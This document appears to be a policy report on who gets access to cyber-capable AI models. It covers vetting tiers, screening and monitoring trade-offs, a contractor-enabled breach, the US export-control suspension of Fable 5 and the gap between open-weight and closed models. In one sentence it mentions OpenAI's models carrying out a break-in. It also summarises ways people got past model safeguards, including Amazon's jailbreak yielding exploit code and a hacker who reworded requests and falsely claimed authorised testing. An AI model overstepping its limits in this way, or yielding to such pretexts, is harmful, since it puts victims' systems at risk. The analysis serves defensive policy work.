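An individual who applies for Defense Access shows a photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team applicants also need evidence of their work. A security firm can show that the public CVE list recently credited it with finding a flaw, or that it has an industry accreditation. A small firm without either can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers, publishes information about its testing services and can show a recent report or client reference. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* recommends evidence that its staff can check independently, such as a listing in a public registry, because a LinkedIn profile is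 usually not enough.

Some activity is prohibited in every tier, including extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data. Anthropic keeps users' data by default to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time. If an organisation in one of the upper two tiers exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it complies again.

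An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October, listed reasons for rejecting an organisation. Anthropic considers whether a government could force the organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. An honest and competent applicant could therefore be rejected because of its location or customers.

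### Broad access or a short list

In the spring, OpenAI admitted many defenders and checked who they were, while Anthropic picked organisations whose code mattered most. The best choice depends partly on who can repair a flaw. Only Microsoft can change the official version of Windows, so giving it early access helps every Windows user. But Microsoft cannot fix a login system that a hospital has set up badly, so the hospital needs its own access or somebody to help it.

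A short list also suits a new and poorly understood capability, because the developer can work closely with each partner and has fewer accounts to protect. A short list becomes harder to justify as similar models spread, since the defenders left off it will face attackers who have those models. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need advanced cyber tools.

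Five of Glasswing's 11 outside launch partners (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) also took part in OpenAI's programme, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). The best-resourced defenders could compare the two companies' models, while many others had access to neither.

Small utilities, schools and hospitals may be eligible for OpenAI's programme but lack the staff to use it. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that a hospital also needs people who can supervise a new tool and fit it into existing systems without disrupting care. They want governments to fund tools for particular sectors and send engineers to install them. They cite an American programme that is spending more than $40 million to find and patch flaws in hospital equipment, using simulated hospitals for testing.

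OpenAI has tried to reduce the problem by offering $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support over six months. Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*, reports that the offer gives priority to defenders with few resources. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists local governments, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers among those who can register. The training and support may matter more to a small utility than the subsidised access, which it may have no staff to use.

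Glasswing selected organisations to take part, so independent researchers had no obvious route in. They can now get Anthropic's Defense Access and OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, but both companies reserve their offensive tiers for organisations. A freelancer who finds a flaw may therefore be unable to get a model's help in proving that it is exploitable.

Volunteer maintainers got some help from the start through open-source foundations, and individual maintainers can now apply for Defense Access. To get it, they still need a paid plan, a verified identity and time to handle whatever the model finds.

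Developers may also miss important defenders because they know too little about the threats. *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that companies design their programmes without the classified intelligence available to the US government. The paper found that federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators were less involved than technology firms. Just Security adds that foreign governments had little access to Mythos and that Glasswing leaves too much to one company's judgement.

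### How well screening and monitoring work together

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a programme and 50 of them are malicious. If the identity check stops 90 percent of the malicious applicants and rejects 5 percent of the honest ones, it will stop 45 malicious applicants, admit 5, and reject about 500 honest ones. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any scheme with few attackers among its applicants.

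| | Malicious | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | 50 | 9,950 |
| Rejected by the check | 45 | 498 |
| Admitted | 5 | 9,452 |

The check rejects about 500 defenders and 45 attackers. Because only 8 percent of rejected applicants are malicious, a rejection is weak evidence that an applicant is malicious, and rejected applicants should be able to appeal or provide more documents.

A stricter check might stop 98 percent of the attackers but reject 20 percent of the defenders. It would admit one attacker instead of five and turn away 1,990 defenders instead of 498. For each additional attacker it stopped, the programme would turn away about 373 more defenders.

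Monitoring can achieve a similar result while affecting fewer defenders. Suppose the programme keeps the original check and then watches how people use the model. If monitoring flags 80 percent of the admitted attackers and 1 percent of the defenders, it flags four attackers and about 95 defenders. One attacker remains, as with the stricter check, but about 95 defenders face a review, whereas the stricter check would have excluded almost 1,500 more defenders.

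Since 95 of the 99 flags are false alarms, the operator shouldn't permanently close every flagged account. It could suspend only the riskiest features while someone checks whether the user has permission to test the target. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person describes losing access without explanation a day after approval, and another reports the same problem. These posts don't show how common the problem is, but a defender who loses access during an incident may be unable to wait for a specialist to investigate.

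Monitoring also has to be fast. GPT-6.2 Astra once broke into the Zero Energy range in just over five hours, so a weekly review of logs might not find an attack until days after it had succeeded. OpenAI encourages Daybreak customers to use a mode that reviews actions needing special permission before the model carries them out. This can stop a dangerous command in time, but only if the reviewing software recognises the command as dangerous.

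The example also assumes that each attacker applies only once. If an attacker could return with a new identity and had an independent 10 percent chance of admission each time, five attempts would give a 41 percent chance of getting in. About 20 of the 50 attackers would be admitted instead of five. An operator therefore needs to recognise repeat applicants, for example by their devices or payment details, while still letting honest people correct a failed application.

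### The breach through a supplier

Even perfect vetting of applicants cannot stop people who gain access without applying. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a small group gained unauthorised access to it. Its members belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord, where they gathered information about unreleased AI models.

The group got in partly because one of its members worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group also guessed the model's online address, based on how Anthropic had named the addresses of earlier models. It knew those names from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI systems.

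Bloomberg reported the breach on 21 April, after the group provided screenshots and a live demonstration. The Next Web writes that the members had used the model regularly since launch day. They had reportedly not carried out cyberattacks with it, but they still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. According to reporting cited by Tech Brew (2026), CISA did not have Mythos at the time.

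Anthropic had kept its list of partners short, partly to keep unauthorised people from reaching the model. But suppliers who help a developer test or run a model may also be able to reach it without going through the customer application process. An operator has to give each supplier's employee only the access their job requires, and remove it when the job ends. It should also make sure that nobody can use the model just by knowing its address.

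Monitoring should cover suppliers' accounts as well as customers'. A programme with 50 approved organisations can compare every login with a list of expected people, devices and locations without reading prompts. OpenAI now accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses that the customer has registered, and Anthropic requires users in its upper two tiers to work on devices their organisation controls. Such rules would make it harder for outsiders to use a leaked address or password, but a contractor with a valid login and an approved device could still misuse the model.

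## What happens when a government picks the users or stops a release

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who could use their most cyber-capable models. That month the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of one of its models.

### The withdrawal and return of Anthropic's models

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it.

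Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's filters. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding on to the administration.

David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from both models. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. By midnight the company had switched off both models for everyone.

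The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details about the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence.

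Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but also some outside support. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said almost nobody in the security industry saw a factual basis for the ban, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). If this view is right, the demonstration gave attackers nothing new. Officials may still have worried that a variation of the technique would unlock the more dangerous skills that Fable shares with Mythos. Anthropic said no tester had found a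 jailbreak that broadly unlocked those skills.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining restrictions on both models, ending controls that had lasted 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

During that time Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing and research.

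### The staged release of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the same day Mythos 5 partly returned. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch but was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. OpenAI gave access to about 20 customers, whom it did not name.

Accounts differ on who chose these customers. OpenAI said it had told the government about the partners' participation, while AsiaOne reported that customers needed the administration's approval. An approval requirement would have let officials veto customers, whereas only informing the government would have left the choice to OpenAI.

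OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch.

### How an export rule can apply inside the country

The Commerce Department based its letter to Anthropic on the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology and software as well as physical goods. Under these rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export", meaning it counts as an export to that person's home country.

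If a hospital-software company in Ohio employs a German programmer on a temporary work visa and shows her controlled source code at her desk, the law treats this as an export to Germany, and the company may need a licence. The rule does not apply to a German colleague with permanent residency.

Commerce normally has to follow a slow public process to write a new rule, but it can skip public consultation by sending a company an "is informed" letter. The letter requires that company to have a licence for a particular export, effective immediately. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the June letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

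It is unclear whether the law allows this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the provisions Commerce cited concerns military intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia and China. But the letter covered foreign nationals from every country and did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

Using a hosted model may not involve a "release" of technology at all. Fable's users never see the model's parameters or source code. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release.

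The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to working out a program's source code from its compiled form, which is also possible but laborious. The rules don't treat giving a foreign national the compiled program as a deemed export.

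Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers another theory. If the model's answers contain information needed to build controlled cyberattack tools, giving those answers to a foreigner might itself be an export. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block them. The legal question would then depend partly on the same factual dispute about how serious the jailbreak was.

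In January, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law may not cover such use.

### Why the rule shut down the whole service

Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign nationals. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that people register with an email address and are not asked for their nationality. An IP address gives only a rough location, which users can disguise. Even knowing every user's exact location would not have been enough, because the rule also applied to foreigners in the United States and exempted Americans abroad.

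Many people also use a model through another company's software. If a hospital's booking system sends requests to Fable through a vendor's account, Anthropic may see only the vendor and would have to rely on it to check every hospital employee's nationality. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for such indirect connections, including tools that switch to the newest model automatically.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had said the model was available to hundreds of millions of people. The company could have collected proof of citizenship from some customers if it had been given a few months' notice. Even then, a nationality rule would have been a weak barrier, since an American could have sent the model's answers to anyone.

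Officials may have wanted the shutdown. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government was trying to block Fable for everyone and knew that Anthropic could only comply by switching it off. It cites an official who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which the official thought could happen within weeks.

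The 26 June letter avoided the nationality issue by listing approved organisations and explicitly including their foreign employees. It also let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. Rozenshtein had warned that barring them could deny access to some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

A list of organisations is practical for a restricted model with few customers, but not for a public product. This helps explain why Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first.

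### The trusted-partner list

The government kept a role in choosing early users after July. On 17 July, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that officials were deciding which companies could use the latest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* adds that Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists would need explicit government approval. One of CNBC's sources expected this to happen through Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A White House official replied that the government does not approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily. This does not directly contradict CNBC's report, because the government could approve a list of early users without approving a model's release.

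Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* reports that the law firm A&O Shearman noticed within a day that the executive order had no criteria for trusted partners, and advised companies to approach the relevant agencies early. Another firm, Wilson Sonsini, warned that partners might have to disclose sensitive information and agree to keep collaborating with the government.

The August framework did not publicly settle who would count as a trusted partner or whether foreign governments could qualify, according to Axios. Large companies had a chance to see the rules, but open-source developers were mostly left out, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

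By September, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, membership was one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, but people outside the administration had little idea how it worked. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed basic unknowns, such as who had access to the framework and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

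A regional power company might want to use a Mythos model to test its own network. It has been able to read Anthropic's requirements for Specialized Access, the top tier, since October. But Anthropic reviews these applicants together with the government, which by early November had not published its criteria for trusted partners. If the power company is rejected, it may not learn whether Anthropic or an official objected, or what it would have to change.

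### Is this licensing?

Under a licensing system, a company needs official permission before it can sell a product. Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that frontier models now need such permission in practice. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a right-leaning think tank, reached the same conclusion in June. The argument has four premises:

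1. The government can take a model off the market immediately, without a new law, as it did with Fable 5.
2. It will do this to a developer that refuses an informal request.
3. Other developers know this and therefore treat requests as orders.
4. The government then decides when the restrictions end.

If all four are true, a developer needs the government's consent to release a model, whatever the official name for the process.

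Good evidence supports the first and fourth premises. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Even after he lifted the controls, Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government on restoring Mythos 5 to more of its partners.

The second premise relies on accounts from Sacks and an anonymous official, who had reason to portray Anthropic as uncooperative. But their version supports the critics' argument, because it makes the government's action look more like a penalty for refusing a request.

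The third premise is the weakest. Altman's message shows the government's request changed OpenAI's plans, but not that the company complied out of fear. OpenAI also said a phased release made sense because it was uncertain about the model's risks. The Center for American Progress infers that OpenAI must have taken note of what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. This is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it.

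The executive order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing, which the administration's defenders can cite, did not protect Anthropic. The disclaimer covers only one section of the order, and Commerce relied on export law instead.

Another reply is that both restrictions were short, lasting less than the 30 days that the order allows for voluntary government testing. This limited the harm, but access still required the government's permission, and customers did not know in advance how long they would have to wait. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) adds that Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again.

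A government may also need an emergency power to stop access to a model first and settle the technical questions later. Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out the case for this in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If a jailbreak does give criminals a powerful hacking tool, waiting two weeks for an agreed assessment could allow serious harm. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. The risk is a good reason to have such a power, but having it means that the government can stop a release. The argument also applies better to Fable 5 than to GPT-5.6 Sol, for which officials announced no comparable discovery.

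"Licensing in practice" is a fair description of how the government treated these companies' newest models in June and July. It is less clear whether later models have needed the same consent, because the framework is secret and two cases are a small sample. The Foundation for American Innovation also objects that even the administration did not seem to know what would satisfy it. Applicants for an ordinary licence can at least find out the requirements.

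### What critics, officials and the companies want

Some critics want the government to have the power to intervene but object to how it did so. Transformer argues that licensing might be necessary, because private companies should not decide alone which risks society bears. It objects that officials acted after the release, without a formal test or an agreed threshold. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, complained that political appointees were choosing who got access, company by company.

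Anthropic's position is similar. Two days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing of frontier models for cyber and other risks, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted the government to be able to block models with unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism. Anthropic objected that the June ban did not follow a transparent process based on technical facts.

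Other critics oppose any government control over access. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in May that voluntary testing by CAISI was enough and needed no new law. It warned that whichever administration inherited any regulatory choke point would eventually use it as a political tool. R Street considers export controls unsuitable for online services, and points out that the president promised in his own AI plan to keep companies free of red tape.

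These critics have good reason to worry about political abuse, but rejecting a new law would not remove the government's existing power. Unless a court rules that export law does not cover hosted models, Commerce could send another letter at any time. A statute could add limits missing from the current arrangement, but it would also make the government's power to stop a release more secure.

The administration says it is working with developers voluntarily and protecting national security, but its allies are divided. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Sacks defended the action against Fable but by the end of June was warning that restricting access to the best American models could undermine the president's strategy. He wrote "This is how you lose the AI race" after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July.

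OpenAI opposed permanent government control of access but not all regulation. An executive told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations, because no developer should make such decisions alone. Just Security's analysis is sceptical of this kind of support, arguing that leading companies may welcome a system based on official discretion because they have good access to officials and their smaller rivals do not.

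### Five tests for an intervention

A government that stops a release or picks the users should publish its criteria, state its reasons, set a time limit, allow an appeal and treat rival companies equally. The interventions in 2026 fell well short of most of these standards.

| Test | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Trusted-partner list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Fail | Fail | Fail |
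| Stated reasons | Mostly fail: no specifics in the letter | Mostly fail: only general concerns about cyber risk | Fail |
| Time limit | Fail, though the ban lasted only 18 days | Fail, though approval came after 12 days | Fail |
| Appeal | Mostly fail: no fast, independent review | Unclear: OpenAI could in theory refuse the request | Fail: no published procedure |
| Equal treatment | Doubtful | Partial pass: Anthropic also faced limits | Unknown, because the criteria and members are secret |

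Commerce never published a threshold for how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify a ban. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun drafting a severity scale that could help set one. The current proposal scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

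By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two, since weaker models could do the same work and the technique unlocked only narrow behaviour. It might score higher on ease of discovery, because it involved little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. A government could announce in advance which scores would lead to a suspension. It should have its own experts do the scoring, because developers benefit from low scores.

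Officials can explain a decision without telling attackers how a jailbreak works. They could give the developer the full evidence in writing and publish a short summary for its customers. In this case, the public could read the letter only because Bloomberg obtained and published it four days later.

**Time limits.** If the law had let Commerce suspend a model for 14 days and required new evidence for an extension, the ban on Fable 5 would have expired on 26 June unless officials had produced that evidence. They would still have had two weeks to deal with a real emergency.

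**Appeal.** Anthropic negotiated an end to the restrictions. Another company, Legion Legaltech, challenged them in federal court on 23 June, but the Commerce Department lifted them a week later. An ordinary lawsuit is too slow to help when restrictions are this brief. A useful appeal would need a judge or panel that could see secret evidence and decide within days.

**Equal treatment.** Commerce banned Anthropic's models by order, while OpenAI received a request before its launch. The difference might be justified, because Fable 5 was already public and officials believed someone had broken its safeguards. But the administration was also in a long-running dispute with Anthropic. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete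 Hegseth celebrated the June ban as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

This history does not prove that the ban was a punishment. But according to Anthropic's tests, GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models when it imposed the ban. Officials could have tried Amazon's tasks on GPT-5.5 before sending the letter.

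## How long restricted access keeps capabilities from attackers

Company access programmes and government lists of approved users are both based on the claim that if defenders get a cyber-capable model before attackers do, they can find and fix flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited. This head start lasts from when a defender gets the model until an attacker can get an equally capable one without vetting.

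Restricted access keeps a capability from attackers only until they can get it by downloading an open-weight model, using a rival company's public product or buying a stolen account. The date is easiest to establish for open-weight models, because developers publish the weights on a known day and testers can compare the models with older closed ones.

### The measured gap between closed and open-weight models

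In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months.

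AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. AISI also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or just loses track of a long plan. Because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, the true gap may be slightly smaller.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6. But GLM-5.2 scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. Models score higher the closer their exploits come to full control.

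Later in July, the two institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the most cyber-capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished the attack in one of ten runs. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average.

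Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps with the same token budget, which would put Kimi K3 five to six months behind on this range. The institutes did not convert these results into months themselves.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored as high on Epoch AI's index of cyber capability as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In the spring, Lyptus Research had found a gap of about 5.7 months using time horizons on 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*.

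These estimates are close given how much their methods differ, but several of the benchmarks are public. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of general abilities, suggests that public benchmarks make the gap look almost half its real size. GLM-5.2 may be an example. Z.ai ranked it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found that it did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had kept private.

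The gap between open-weight and closed models also seems to be longer in cyber ability than in general ability. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the best public closed models when its weights came out on 4 November. Anyone planning cyber defences should therefore use measurements of the cyber gap.

AISI warned that its July figure does not predict whether open-weight models will replicate a sudden jump in capability like those seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The figure came from comparisons with closed models released up to February 2026, before those jumps. Other developers may need much longer to catch up if a jump depends on a method they don't know, or less time if it mostly comes from more training of a familiar kind.

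### A worked example: Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up, which is AISI's figure, the first one of equal ability would appear between 7 August and 7 November. Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months gives 7 October to 7 November. At the slower pace of 2025, when the lag was up to ten months, an equal model could have come as late as 7 February 2027.

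Kimi K3, whose weights were due for release on 27 July, did not yet match Mythos Preview. It produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench. Its results on The Last Ones are much weaker evidence of a gap, because one success in ten attempts is statistically compatible with the first Mythos Preview checkpoint's three in ten.

GLM-5.3 came closer to Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced it in mid-August and held back the weights for two weeks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic and dated 29 September, says that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", since GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the result as near rather than equal. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months also points to a slightly weaker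 model, because counting back from GLM-5.3's August release gives January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview.

Even so, GLM-5.3 could do serious damage. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave it security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model worked out the underlying flaws and produced working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. In the attack they describe, loading a web page is enough to let the attacker read the victim's files and steal saved passwords. Starting from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, so this does not prove that GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws.

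The best evidence of a match came on 8 December in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which reports results from three new ranges with stronger defences than the older ones. According to Epoch AI, Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks, so an open-weight model that performs comparably to Mythos 5 has very probably caught up with Mythos Preview at this kind of attack. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro had been public since 4 November, three days before the predicted period ended.

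The estimate also fits Mythos 5. Anthropic released it on 9 June, 148 days (just under five months) before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

The length of the head start also depends on when each defender got access.

| Access to a Mythos model from | Until GLM-5.3's weights, late August | Until Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, 4 November |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April (first Glasswing partners) | About 20 weeks | 30 weeks |
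| 2 June (about 150 more organisations) | About 12 weeks | 22 weeks |
| 6 October (expanded programme) | None | 4 weeks |

These are upper limits, because organisations had to pass checks before they could start. A hospital that never got access had no head start of its own, though it benefited from any fixes its software suppliers made in time.

By the same method, a gap of four to seven months after OpenAI confirmed GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating on 1 September would put an open-weight equivalent between January and April 2027. The forecast for Mythos Preview was right, but one correct forecast is limited evidence that the next jump in capability will spread at the same speed. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range.

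### What shortens the head start

A company can restrict only its own model, and a rival may release a comparable one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and was publicly available within weeks of the Mythos announcement. The public version had safeguards, but AISI's testers got past them within hours. For an attacker who could do the same, restricting Mythos Preview delayed access to similar capabilities by only weeks. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI point out that no cyber catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release.

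Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, can copy only the abilities that appear in those answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is why Kimi K3 was good at general tasks but weak at exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from Claude would contain few examples of that work. If this is right, safeguards slow down rival developers as well as criminals.

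Restricted access probably keeps these capabilities from attackers only temporarily. A White House memorandum in April said that distilled models, which are trained on another model's answers, do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that the cyber skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 already contradicted this. In *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes all of that model's gains over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model. Its scores on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled, and Z.ai writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai may have used other models' answers in that training, but a developer can also train a model without them by having it practise on hacking tasks that a program checks automatically.

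On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers combine freely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models. Martin mentions no case of a restricted model being resold, though outsiders had gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor on the day it was announced.

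The rise began just after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, but the timing does not show that GLM-5.3 caused it. The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses being exploited are new and that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability. The tools make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but older models can do that too.

Some attackers do not need a reseller. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models he was carrying out an authorised test. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus flagged nine violations and GPT-5.2 flagged one, and he got past these by rewording his requests. Restricting the strongest model would not have stopped him, because he never used it.

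### Restrict and use the time, or release widely

AISI and Anthropic treat the gap before a comparable open-weight model is released as time to prepare. On that view, restricting access is worthwhile even if it lasts only a few months, provided that defenders use those months to fix flaws. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by June, but the benefit depends on how many are fixed before the open-weight model is released.

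Restricting access cannot keep dangerous models from criminals permanently, but a delay can still help. In 20 weeks, a browser maker can protect hundreds of millions of people if it finds and repairs the right flaws. Uren considers keeping these models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on securing their systems. The case of the hacker with ordinary accounts supports a conclusion narrower than his, that organisations with basic weaknesses are in danger whether or not the best models are restricted.

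According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argues that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, rather than controlled by a few companies. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) likewise favours a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread. Open-weight models are also cheaper. AISI estimated that a full run on one of its ranges cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.6.

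Open models can also help when a closed model refuses. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models because the safeguards on American frontier models hindered its work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Wide release gives attackers the same tools as defenders on the same day, but defenders still need time to patch. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on the safeguarded Claude models they tried.

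There is still little evidence about the overall effect. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited the question after a wave of disclosures of serious vulnerabilities in October. He noted reports that incident responders were under strain, but thought this looked like a sign that the system was working, with more people and money going into repairs.

Limiting a model to a short list of vetted users becomes harder to justify as comparable models spread. For models at the level of Mythos Preview, most of the justification was gone by 4 November, when anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

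### Controls on open-weight publication

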